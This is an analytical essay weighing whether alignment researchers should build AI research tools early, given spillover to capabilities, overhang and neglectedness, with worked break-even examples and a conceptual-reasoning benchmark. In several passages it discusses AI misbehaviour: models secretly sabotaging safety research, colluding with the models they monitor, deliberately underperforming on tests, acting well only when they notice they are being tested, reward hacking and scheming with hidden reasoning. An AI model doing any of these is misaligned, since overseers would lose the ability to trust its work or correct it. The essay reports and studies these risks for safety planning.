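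Using real data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents launched. At that rate, a two-point gain, which is the difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, would raise productivity by about 19%, less than the roughly 32% needed for the acceleration to sustain itself.

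The estimate comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so METR's doubts about surveys may apply to it. Cunningham and colleagues describe its uncertainty as vast, but they find ample evidence that the true figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. If that acceleration began, the 8-year clock in the earlier example would speed up by itself. The alignment clock would speed up too, but by less if it depended on human judgement.

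A shortage of computing power could prevent this speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power as a possible bottleneck, along with data and human labour. A capabilities team that spends much of its time waiting for large experiments gains less from faster coding. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power, although that could change if researchers had to test different ways of training large models from scratch.

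This difference could favour alignment. Suppose coding takes 75% of the time in experimental alignment research and 40% in capabilities research. By Amdahl's law, a tool that makes coding ten times faster would make the alignment research 3.1 times as fast and the capabilities research 1.6 times as fast. In the two-clock example, alignment would then be ready after about 3.3 years, and dangerous capability would arrive after about 5.1 years.

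But if most of the remaining alignment work were conceptual, and coding took up only 6% of it, the same tool would make that work 6% faster. Alignment would need 9.5 years and dangerous capability would still arrive after 5.1 years, so the tool would widen the gap from 2 years to more than 4.

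## The argument for building early

People who build alignment tools before the models that will run them exist usually accept that some of their work may help capabilities research. They think the benefit to alignment is larger. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI companies will produce stronger models whether or not anyone builds alignment tools.
2. Without preparation, alignment researchers will start using those models late.
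3. Preparation shortens this integration delay.
4. The time gained is valuable.
5. The builders add little to capabilities, because companies already build general research tools and the parts that the builders add are specific to alignment.

A member of the team behind the 2022 survey made most of these points in an early version of the argument. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the case more broadly, for any AI application that helps people handle catastrophic risks. Its examples include forecasting and negotiation tools as well as automated alignment research.

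Being wrong about some of these premises is worse than being wrong about others. If stronger models never arrive, the builders have wasted some effort, but if their work adds a lot to capabilities, they have made the problem worse.

### Whether stronger models will come anyway

The argument assumes only that AI progress wouldn't slow down if one team decided not to build its tools, which can be true even if progress could be stopped. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt explain that a small group has trouble slowing a technology down because others can take the place of developers or investors who drop out, and only one developer needs to make the breakthrough. But a group that wants to speed up something helpful can just start, and few people will object.

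Governments, or companies acting together, could still slow AI down. In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt observed in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* that few AI companies had officially said that slowing down could ever be good. That has changed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports on a 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This is only a request so far, but it makes the first premise less certain.

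A slowdown would make early preparation less urgent, because a six-month integration delay matters much less if the next model is two years away. Alignment tools would still be useful, since researchers would have longer to use them with the models they already had.

The premise is also not a reason to develop stronger models sooner. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* is optimistic about how much models only slightly better than today's could help with safety research. But it rejects the strategy of pushing capabilities until AI is extremely useful for alignment and then stopping, because AI development takes longer to stop the more momentum it has.

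### How late alignment researchers are

Coordinal wrote in 2025 that safety research lagged behind capabilities research in adopting agents. *Building AI Research Fleets* similarly says the leading AI companies are already building the infrastructure for automated research, and urges safety groups to catch up. The problem goes back to at least 2022, when *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* suggested that most researchers, including those in alignment, underrated GPT-3. The survey team often heard complaints about the model's limits from people who had barely tried it or had prompted it poorly.

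These are impressions from people who wanted more work of this kind. They don't measure how long alignment teams take to adopt a model, or whether capabilities teams are faster. Anthropic's alignment team moved almost all of its coding to Claude Code within a year, which doesn't look slow. The premise is more plausible for groups outside the AI companies, and for work other than coding.

The phrase "integration delays", which Coordinal quoted when it sought funding, comes from a rough calculation by Greenblatt. He supposed that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all mental work would arrive within four years, and asked how much earlier AI could speed up safety research before then. On a fairly optimistic view, researchers might have one year with AI that makes the work three times as fast and another with AI that makes it ten times as fast. Compared with two ordinary years,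 they would gain

(3 − 1) + (10 − 1) = 11 years of research.

Greenblatt thought they might lose half of that, leaving 5.5 years, or about 6 in his rounded figures. If preparation reduced the loss from 50% to 40%, researchers would keep 6.6 years, a gain of more than a year.

But integration delays are only one of three causes he gives for the loss. The others are safety precautions and the possibility that safety and security work may be harder to speed up than other research. Safety results are difficult to check, so people may fail to get good work out of a model that is capable of it. Some security work also involves physical tasks or dealing with people. Better elicitation could help people get good safety work out of models, but research tools can't do physical tasks such as installing locks.

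About five of the six years also come from the faster AI, and helping researchers use it sooner is only a benefit if they have good reason to believe that it isn't sabotaging their work.

### What people can prepare

Forethought describes four means of bringing a helpful application forward: data, scaffolds, computing power and adoption.

Work on data includes collecting training examples and deciding how to score a task. To prepare for automated research in a field, people could save the working notes and conversations behind its papers, which show how researchers reached their results. A good scoring method lets developers train a model on the task automatically and gives them a target. But training a model to score well on one task may, as a side effect, make it better at others.

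A scaffold or some light training can make an existing model much better at a particular job. Forethought points out that even if the next model makes this work obsolete, people may already have used the improved model to produce something that lasts, such as better training data.

As AI does more of the research, progress in a field will depend increasingly on how much computing power people assign to it. Forethought therefore suggests winning the support of company leaders and governments in advance. Adoption covers anything else that stops people from using an application, such as a confusing interface, a lack of trust, or a missing privacy system that a cautious organisation would require.

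The best answer to the objection that a new model could build its own tools in an afternoon is that securing computing power and getting a company to adopt the tools would still take longer. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists several things that better AI would speed up very little. Improving hardware and physical security can take months or years, and so can changing an organisation's habits. A safety method that needs a large training run also needs political support inside the company, at a time when every other team wants the same processors.

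Hobbhahn wants safety teams to have procedures that improve on the day a new model comes out, as coding tools such as Cursor do. He gives the example of a team that wants to put a new model to work on safety, with a trusted model watching it. Before the release, the team prepares tests for three things:

- whether a model would collude with another model that it was supposed to watch
- whether a model is deliberately doing badly on tests
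- whether a model shows signs of serious misalignment

The team also prepares the tasks the model will do, such as automated attacks on the team's own defences. When the model arrives, the team runs the tests and, if the results are good enough, gives the model those tasks.

Hobbhahn distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a procedure that people have designed, from research automation, in which AI also comes up with the ideas. In 2025 he was much more sceptical that models could do research automation, but he thought people could still prepare for it by writing clearly defined research proposals and deciding how to judge the results. He expects AI as good as the top human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He aims to stay at least a few months ahead, so that each AI system can help make the next one safer as soon as possible.

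Short projects suit that aim. *Automating AI Safety* (2025) proposes several, each taking between a week and three months, that would help coding agents run safety experiments. If a new model makes a three-week project obsolete after six months, the builders have lost little.

The whole purpose of the team behind Seed, the planning workflow, was to reduce the integration delay, but it had trouble keeping up with new models and left adoption too late. In early 2026 its remaining founder spent about a month improving a scaffold for Claude Sonnet 4. By his own figures, its average score on a set of research-engineering tasks rose from 0.55 to 1.62. Such a large improvement with the same model supports the idea that preparation can get more out of a model than people get by default. But Sonnet 4 was already about nine months old, and newer models soon matched the result. When the founder showed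 a friend a rough working version of the app, the friend couldn't work out how to use it. He wound the organisation down that spring.

### What a few months are worth

Forethought argues that even a small speed-up to an important application can matter when AI is improving quickly, because a few months may separate two very different levels of capability. It might even change which of two capabilities arrives first. Forethought doesn't think anyone can bring such an application forward by decades.

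For example, suppose a model that can secretly sabotage safety research will appear in month 20, and a reliable way to detect such sabotage will appear in month 21. If someone brings the detection method forward by two months, it arrives a month before the model instead of a month after. If the method were due in month 30, the same two months would still leave it eight months late.

Nobody knows these dates in advance, so the builder is really buying a chance of reversing the order. Suppose the detection method is equally likely to arrive at any time from 24 months before the dangerous model to 24 months after it. A two-month speed-up then reverses the order with a probability of

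2 / 48 ≈ 4%.

If the project also brings the dangerous model forward by a month, the net gain is one month and the chance of success falls to about 2%. Spillover therefore directly reduces the chance of success. A 2% chance could still justify a small team's work if the danger is severe enough, but the case is much weaker than the original example suggests.

The order of work can matter within safety research too. Hobbhahn points out that a model may behave well because it has realised it is being tested. Researchers therefore need a way to measure or reduce this awareness before they rely on tests of alignment. He also thinks it quite plausible that a period of three months to three years will largely determine whether AI turns out well or badly. If he is right, people who spend the first months of that period setting up their tools will lose an important part of it.

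Time gained before the crucial period could be worth much less. Forethought itself advises people to leave some work until AI can do it with little effort. If a model in 2028 can repeat a month of this year's research in an afternoon, doing that research sooner achieves little unless somebody needs the result before then. A summary of the literature can probably wait, unlike a test for next year's model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that an early gain may compound, because an application that improves sooner can help people improve it further. They don't expect the compounding to continue forever, but it might last until the crucial period begins.

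### If companies will build the tools anyway

The claim that preparation shortens the delay is in tension with the claim that builders add little to capabilities. Suppose an alignment team is building a research agent, and an AI company will start selling a similar one in five months. The team gains at most five months by finishing first, and if its agent spreads, capabilities researchers also gain at most five months. So the team can't claim that its agent makes a big difference to alignment and then excuse the boost to capabilities because the company would have built a similar agent anyway.

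The usual reply is to divide the tool into parts. The team can leave the general agent to the company and spend the five months on what alignment researchers will need to use it well. In 2022 the survey team listed such work, including collecting alignment texts, learning how alignment researchers work, and making the tools very easy for them to use. Alignment researchers can then use the company's agent as soon as it goes on sale, and the team has done nothing to make it arrive sooner.

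Forethought thinks outsiders may be able to bring the most obviously profitable AI applications forward by only a few weeks or months. It thinks they may be able to bring others forward by many months or even years if those applications are less profitable, harder to imagine or held back by something else. Tests for deception and records of how alignment researchers judge evidence seem to belong in the second group.

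The strength of this reply depends on how much of the delay the alignment-specific parts cause. If a general agent makes researchers 25% more productive and the alignment-specific parts raise that to 30%, the builders can claim only the extra 5 percentage points as their benefit. To claim the full 30%, they would also have to count the general agent's spillover as a harm.

AI companies also have alignment teams that build such tools for their own use. In the comments on Hobbhahn's essay, one reader suggested that people who want to automate safety work should first try to join one of those teams, because the work requires the best models and a lot of computing power. Someone who was raising money for an outside organisation disagreed. They argued that nobody tells outside groups to stop doing interpretability or testing models because companies do it too, and that an outside organisation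 could work with safety researchers whom the companies are less likely to help.

The same commenter thought the main obstacle was infrastructure, which could take more than two years to set up, and hoped that good scaffolds would make current models as useful for safety research as the next generation. But scaffolds that good would also be extremely useful to capabilities researchers, unless almost all of the gain came from knowledge specific to safety.

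Alignment tools may be neglected because they have few customers, which also makes them difficult to keep going. The team behind Seed raised $125,000 in 2025 and spent more than half of it on computing and contractors. Seed's founder learned that investors mostly wanted security products.

### When a tool brings powerful AI closer

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt offer a test for whether an application is worth accelerating even if it might bring powerful AI closer. They first consider applications peripheral to AI research, such as automated negotiation. These might shorten timelines by attracting investment to AI, or lengthen them by drawing talented people away from more central work. They expect the net effect to be very small, so a builder can focus on whether the application is useful.

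Automated research is different, because methods that automate research in one field may help automate it in another. For an application like this, they weigh the expected benefit of having it earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if the builder didn't work on it and powerful AI arrived later. Better preparation might mean better laws, stronger security or more progress in other safety research.

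Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't say whether the benefits of building early outweigh the harm of speeding up capabilities. People disagree about how bad it would be for powerful AI to arrive sooner, but both writers think that on any view, the benefits will probably be greater in some cases. They also expect the case for building early to grow stronger, because going without an application does more harm as AI takes over more of the important work.

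To see how the comparison works, take a tool that makes 500 alignment researchers 30% more productive, and suppose that early preparation lets them use it for five extra months. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) They gain

500 × 0.30 × 5 = 750 researcher-months.

Now suppose the project also speeds up AI in general, so that dangerous AI arrives one day sooner. Each of the 500 researchers loses a day in which to prepare for it, and together they lose 500 / 30, or about 17 researcher-months. The project breaks even if it brings dangerous AI forward by

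750 / (500 / 30) = 45 days.

If it brings dangerous AI forward by less than that, the researchers come out ahead.

If the tool brings dangerous AI a day closer, alignment researchers lose a day of work, but so do security engineers, officials drafting rules and diplomats negotiating agreements, most of whom wouldn't use the tool. If 5,000 people in total do safety work that has to be finished before dangerous AI arrives, a one-day loss adds up to about 167 months of work, and the break-even point falls to 4.5 days.

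The answer also changes if the benefit is smaller than the builders hoped:

| Case | Researcher-months gained | Break-even with 500 people affected | Break-even with 5,000 people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 750 | 45 days | 4.5 days |
| Only half the researchers use the tool | 375 | 22.5 days | 2.3 days |
| A company releases an equally good tool after one month | 150 | 9 days | 0.9 days |
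| The builders' own parts add only 5 percentage points | 125 | 7.5 days | 0.8 days |

The last two rows quantify the tension between building early and relying on companies to build the same thing. A company's competing product reduces the break-even point from 45 days to 9. It should also reduce the spillover, so the builders have to count both effects.

The example probably favours the builders in one respect, because it values every month of research equally. The lost days come at the end, when researchers will have better AI. If they are three times as productive by then, each lost day means losing three times as much research, and the original break-even point falls from 45 days to 15. But the example also assumes that the whole acceleration lasts until dangerous AI arrives, which is doubtful if faster progress now means slower progress later.

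Builders can't dismiss the cost just because there are few of them, since a tool speeds up the work of everybody who uses it.

It is easier to judge the break-even point as a speed-up than as a number of days. Suppose the tool's effect on capabilities research also lasts five months, or about 150 days. If it speeds up that research by 3%, it brings dangerous AI forward by 4.5 days. More generally, a project comes out ahead if

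capabilities speed-up < alignment speed-up × (tool users / people affected).

With 500 users, 5,000 people affected and a 30% gain for alignment, the gain for capabilities has to stay below 3%, less than a tenth of the gain for alignment. A collection of deceptive transcripts could plausibly meet that standard, since few capabilities researchers would have much use for it, but a general research agent might not. If one company did a tenth of the world's capabilities research and the agent made that company 30% faster, capabilities research as a whole would speed up by about 3%, cancelling the entire benefit.

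## Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

A tool that speeds up AI today may not bring dangerous AI closer by the same amount. In 2023 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, argued that improving agents early shortens the time until dangerous AI by less than it seems to, because it makes later progress slower.

### Using up the easy gains

Christiano's argument concerns an overhang, meaning unused potential in existing models that a small further investment could release quickly. He compared it to dry tinder. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and good agents made a big difference to what AI could do, a modest increase in spending on agents could suddenly make AI much more powerful.

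People who improve agents early find the easy improvements that investors would otherwise have found all at once in a later rush. Those investors then have to look for harder improvements, so they make slower progress. AI becomes more powerful sooner, but the period when it is most powerful lasts longer.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was plausible. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now. Together, these guesses give the value of a one-day speed-up, measured in present days:

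net value = (days given back × value of a later day) − 1

The 1 is the day lost now.

| Days given back | If a later day is worth 1 | If a later day is worth 2 | If a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

With Christiano's own guesses, the loss and the gain cancel out. People lose the whole day if they recover none of it later, and gain the equivalent of 0.8 days if they recover 0.9 days.

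How much of a speedup is cancelled by slower progress later depends mainly on how neglected the field is. Suppose dangerous AI is 1,000 days away and someone speeds up agents by 10 days. If later slowing cancels half of that, dangerous AI arrives after 995 days rather than 990. Across all kinds of progress, the average share cancelled has to be 0, because speeding everything up by a day brings dangerous AI exactly a day closer. Christiano therefore expected the share to be above 0 in neglected fields, since investment in them can still grow easily, and below 0 in heavily funded ones.

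He valued a later day more for two reasons. First, once AI is visibly risky, many more people will work on the risk, and they can study failures in systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Second, governments respond mostly to what AI can already do. He thought that one day of policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

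AI will also do much of the research by then, which makes a later day both more valuable and harder to regain. He thought these effects cancelled out, so he omitted them from the estimate.

### Doubts about the days given back

Work on agents also teaches people how to build them. One commenter pointed out that this know-how would help people use the next, stronger model sooner, which would reduce the number of days given back. Christiano had encountered the argument that early progress builds momentum, but he thought theory and the previous ten years of AI both pointed the other way. He admitted the question wasn't straightforward.

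Another commenter pointed out that the argument assumes the next big advance won't be the catastrophic one, since slower progress after a catastrophe would not help.

There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up suddenly after being held back. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* draws on several hundred graphs of technological progress to look for cases where outside forces halted a technology while its main ingredient kept improving. The closest match is the land speed record. It stalled in 1939, when war diverted industry, and made little progress until 1963, when the first jet-powered car broke it. The record then rose quickly for two years but did not quite return to its earlier trend.

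This is a reason to lower the estimate of days given back slightly. AI Impacts studied what happens after a ban or another outside interruption, and it suggests that catch-up is rare because bans tend to last and drive away investors and skilled people. Nobody banned agents, and investors were keen on AI in 2023.

### What Christiano didn't recommend

Christiano was defending publishing information about what agents can do, at a time when ARC Evals (now METR) was deciding how much of its test results to share. He wasn't proposing that people speed up agents, though faster progress would be a side effect of publishing.

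He was ambivalent about the net effect of better agents, though he tentatively guessed it was positive. He was hesitant about deliberately speeding up their development to improve safety, and strongly discouraged anyone from making that their project. Capabilities researchers would be looking for the same improvements anyway, so a safety researcher could add little.

He had made a similar argument about RLHF. In a later discussion of both cases, a participant objected to describing the days regained through slower progress later as a benefit that offsets the harm. Those days make the side effect smaller, but the project still needs some other benefit to be worth doing. For an alignment tool, that benefit has to be the help it gives alignment research.

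### Are readable agents safer?

Christiano also thought that better agents could make AI safer, a benefit the formula leaves out. People can read and understand the steps taken by agents like AutoGPT, which gives them more chances to notice a problem and intervene. The model picks steps that a person would probably approve of, so nobody has to give it a measurable goal that it could learn to game. A good scaffold also lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability, and he considered weaker models less likely to be deceptive. He therefore preferred a smaller model in a better scaffold to a larger model with the same overall ability.

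A commenter replied that companies would instead use end-to-end training, in which the agent attempts a whole complicated task and the developers reward the final result. The model would then do more of its planning internally, where people can't read it. The commenter considered this one of the worst ways for AI to develop, because the resulting agents would be hard to audit or align.

Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference to performance, probably less than RLHF had. He offered to bet that models would gain more and more from reasoning in writing and using tools, compared with answering at once. Someone else gave the example of Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that depends on an elaborate scaffold. They argued that because training is expensive, for many tasks somebody will build a clumsy scaffold that works before anyone trains a model to do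 without it. The first commenter suspected that a company like OpenAI would simply train the model more.

The commenter was right about training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months the company's gains came from reinforcement learning and other training done after the base model was finished. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model that received 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor. Its later training used more computing power than the training of its base model.

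Christiano's bet on written reasoning has done better. Toby Ord finds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from their ability to use much longer written reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. So end-to-end training has produced agents that still write out many of their steps.

Those steps make an agent safer only if they show what it is really doing. In the 2023 discussion, one participant later argued that models are bad at chaining facts together without writing them down, so a scheming model would have to reveal its reasoning. Another replied that models already answer most questions correctly without visible reasoning and need it only for the hardest ones. Those questions become easier as models improve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the amount of reasoning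 that models can do without writing anything down appears to be growing exponentially. If so, an agent's steps will reveal less about how it does a task of any given difficulty.

Christiano also thought that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. But Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who work in agent training and found that reward hacking was a top concern, even though models had become better at avoiding it over the past year.

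These findings remove much of the safety benefit that Christiano hoped for. He said his argument was about better scaffolds, not better end-to-end training, but companies can also use a scaffold for end-to-end training. Sasha Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the real Cursor product. An alignment team that publishes a readable scaffold may similarly be giving companies an environment for training agents end to end.

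### Are agents still neglected?

Work on agents is no longer neglected. Companies train agents in environments, which are practice settings with tasks and usually an automatic grader. A copy of a spreadsheet program, for example, might come with hundreds of tasks such as making a table of revenue by region. Barber and Denain cite a report that, as of September 2025, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. A good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, and each task typically costs between $200 and $2,000.

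Computing power costs far more. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Only part of that goes to agents, and the $1 billion was a plan rather than a confirmed expense. Even so, this is far more than the millions in Christiano's scenario.

By his own reasoning, heavy investment lowers the number of days given back, perhaps to 0 or below. If the figure were now 0.1 and a later day were still worth two present days, the net value would be

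(0.1 × 2) − 1 = −0.8.

If slower progress later gave back only a tenth of the time lost to acceleration now, each later day would have to be worth ten present days to break even. In the break-even example from "The argument for building early", builders could accept twice as much acceleration if half of the lost time came back, but only slightly more if a tenth did.

For someone deciding in 2026, the value of a later day compared with a day now has probably fallen too, because some of the later days that Christiano wanted to save have arrived. Researchers already study misbehaviour in capable agents, and senior people at AI companies have asked governments to help pace automated research. A day lost now is therefore worth more than a day lost in 2023. If Christiano is right to expect several more doublings, later days could still be much more valuable than today's, but there may be less time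 left to regain any lost days.

### Have the easy gains run out?

Ord estimated in November 2025 that companies had nearly exhausted the low-cost gains from reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's published charts, increasing this training about 10,000-fold improved a model as much as giving it 100 times the computing power when answering. The extra training was still worth the cost because companies had started with so little of it.

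In Ord's illustration, building the base model costs 1 unit. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the cost of that stage from 0.01 to 0.1, so the total rose only from 1.01 to 1.1. But once reinforcement learning costs as much as the base model, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further increases became too expensive.

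If he is right, Christiano's mechanism is real. Companies used up the easy gains quickly, and the next ones cost much more. Someone who sped up this work in 2023 may well have slowed later progress. But the same evidence suggests that speeding it up today would slow later progress less, because fewer easy gains remain to drive a later rush.

Epoch AI doubts that Ord's evidence is strong enough. Ord had to read the slopes from a few points on charts whose axes mostly lacked numbers. In a separate study, one training algorithm improved scores more than twice as steeply as another, though with far less computing power than OpenAI used. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. If better algorithms can still produce cheap gains, more of the days lost to faster progress now might be regained later. But if each improvement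 in algorithms leads to others, early work could speed up later progress. Models have kept improving since Ord wrote, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows, but those scores don't measure how much the improvement cost.

### How much unused potential remains

Existing models may also have abilities that nobody has drawn out yet. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that companies leave a lot of potential unused because they hurry to build the next model instead of studying the current one. People didn't know about most of GPT-3's abilities when OpenAI released it, and according to the post, the same is probably true of newer models. The post also points out that looking for unused abilities is itself capabilities research, since a technique that gets more out of an old model will probably work on a new one.

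One reader usefully suggested testing whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people got the most out of them. The founder of Seed came close to showing that they could with his scaffold for Claude Sonnet 4, but only on one set of tasks. Another reader thought that models fail mostly because they aren't clever enough, for example to fix a difficult bug in unfamiliar code, and that scaffolds can't help much with this.

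A third view was that unused potential had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already drawn out the abilities that were easiest to reach. Using huge amounts of computing power on each answer might reveal what models could do 6 to 12 months later, but it would be too expensive to be practical. That may change soon, since Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

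Programming results support this third view. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with little more than a command line and 74% with a better setup, so elaborate scaffolds could add only a little. The much larger gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from features that OpenAI already sold. Both results suggest that if another general coding agent sped up progress now, slower progress later would make up for little of the lost time.

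More room for improvement may remain in messy work that is hard to grade. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop as an experiment, and thought better scaffolding could have prevented many of Claude's mistakes. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies concentrate on work that is valuable and easy to measure. Much alignment research is neither lucrative nor easy to measure, so a tool for its fuzzier tasks might still give back about as many days as Christiano estimated in 2023. But if the tool also worked for other tasks that are hard to grade, it would help companies automate work they can't yet automate, and its spillover could be much larger than another coding agent's.

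## Making models better at the reasoning alignment research needs

Scaffolds and audits leave a model's own abilities unchanged. Some researchers want to improve those abilities, especially conceptual reasoning, or reasoning about questions with no available answer key.

Alignment researchers, for example, need to judge how much a model's good behaviour in tests reveals about what it would do with real power. Capabilities researchers have such questions too. A company might have to choose between spending next year's computing power on a larger version of its current design or on a new design. The capabilities question is easier to check eventually, because the company will find out whether it chose well, but it has to make the decision based only on arguments.

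A search tool for alignment papers mostly helps people who read those papers, but a model that reasons better applies that skill to every task its users give it, including capabilities research.

### Who wants to improve it, and why

Abram Demski, whose alignment research mixes mathematics and philosophy, complained in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024) that language models helped him with programming but gave him "garbage" on research questions. If their code was wrong, he could keep pointing out the faults until it worked. In research conversations, Claude mostly agreed with him and repeated his points. He thought the causes might include a shortage of training text on mathematical philosophy, the difficulty of the subject, and training that led models to try to please the user. He also acknowledged that models help beginners most, and that he might be less skilled at programming than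 at research.

Demski proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers. A researcher would highlight a bad passage in a model's answer, choose or write a correction, and see how it would change the model's other answers before accepting it. He wanted a collaborator that keeps people in charge, and he thought an automated alignment researcher was the wrong goal. He also wanted the researchers to have their own approach to alignment, because a plan only to use AI to speed up alignment work leaves that work undefined.

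Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny are preparing for the handoff that Demski wanted to avoid. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, their February 2026 post for the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes AI systems taking over virtually all safety research and strategy. They would much prefer to have more time, but think a company in a hurry may have no better option. One reader's summary of the argument gives a rough example. If a rival is three months from AI that rapidly improves itself, and dealing with the danger would take people 25 to 125 years of thought, AI systems would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people. A process in which people check everything might manage ten times.

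Greenblatt and Stastny want a company to hand off to a model only slightly more capable than the job requires, because they expect stronger models to be more likely to scheme and harder to control. But a model may be excellent at programming before it can judge a safety strategy. If the company waits for general progress to fix that weakness, it ends up handing off to a stronger and more dangerous model than it would if judgement improved sooner.

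Greenblatt and Stastny aim for AI systems whose judgement is about as good as that of the best human safety experts. Those experts disagree sharply, but Greenblatt and Stastny think AI systems could pursue several of the experts' approaches in parallel. A commenter doubted this, since the experts themselves act on their own views instead of pooling them.

To improve judgement, Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training models on tasks that require it but can still be scored, such as forecasting, and running experiments to find out which kinds of training carry over. They also suggest testing models on unpublished work by research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to see whether a model can reproduce findings it has never read. They don't want to speed up everything a handoff needs. For example, AI systems would have to run projects equivalent to years of work by a large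 company, but working on that skill early would directly speed up capabilities research.

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, hopes that giving AI systems better strategic judgement will lead to a pause in AI development. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* argues that such systems may realise that recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI) is too dangerous while they are still poor at alignment and philosophy. They might then persuade people to pause, or help them do it. The systems would already have to be aligned, because a misaligned one could use the same judgement to take over. One commenter preferred tools that improve people's strategic judgement. Another thought ordinary reasoning would be enough, since a model only has to notice how much the experts disagree about the danger.

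Greenblatt and Stastny point out that a model with good judgement may tell its developer that the company is being reckless, which gives the company a reason to train that honesty out.

A third group, also at Redwood Research, builds datasets and tests. It first asked for money on Manifund, a funding site, to help AI systems handle acausal interactions well. In these interactions, agents that can't affect each other still coordinate, because each can predict how the other reasons. In a later update, Chi Nguyen, a member of the group, explains that much of this research is conceptual and that the group wants useful AI assistants for it as early as possible, so it set out to measure and improve conceptual reasoning through elicitation. The group also believes conceptual research helps many kinds of safety work more than it helps capabilities research. Its next goal was a model that writes good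 critiques of arguments, and Nguyen thought it was close to producing high-quality comments for LessWrong, an online forum.

### Scoring arguments without an answer key

The group published its main results with two Anthropic researchers in August 2026. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests.

The largest, LMCA, contains 560 short texts that each defend a position, and 1,461 arguments against them. The subjects include philosophy, decision theory and risks from AI. Experts rated each argument, and a model has to rate the same arguments. People can agree that a particular objection to a position is weak even if no one can know whether the position is true.

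According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a model that rated every argument 0.2 too high could still score 100. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses a smaller version of the dataset, measures the error in all seven of the ratings that each argument receives, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the expert found the argument reasonably clear, the formula is

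error = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue.

Each term is the gap between the model's rating and the expert's. The formula multiplies centrality by strength, so a strong attack on a side issue gets little credit. Suppose the model's scores are 0.2 higher than the expert's for the overall rating, that product and correctness, and match the expert's on everything else. The model's error is then 0.1 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.16.

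The second test, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For instance, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The third, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve predictions of a model's behaviour or interactions with near-copies of it. Epoch AI notes that these questions have objectively correct answers.

LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the other two tests 20% each. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, because the human ratings are noisy. The highest realistic score for the whole index is therefore about

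(0.6 × 85) + (0.2 × 100) + (0.2 × 100) = 91.

The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

A high LMCA score partly reflects agreement with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments. The team checked her ratings by having four to six people independently rate about 50 of the arguments and then discuss them for seven to eight hours. Human raters agreed with each other much more than models agreed with humans. But raters who work together and share a rubric may also share blind spots, and a model could learn those along with the skill of rating arguments.

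### The case against

A critic of these proposals replied in 2026 that the same weaknesses hold back alignment research and capabilities research. Current models have poor judgement about what to believe, handle messy ideas badly and become unreliable when no one can check the answer. Fixing any of these weaknesses would help people think about alignment, but it would also help a company decide which experiments to run, and the fix would be hard to keep private.

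Faster progress would also hurt safety work that needs time. The critic's examples are campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment technique, and developing ways to verify how other countries use their computing power. Better AI wouldn't necessarily help the campaigners, because AI companies will have the best models and the most computing power for their own lobbying.

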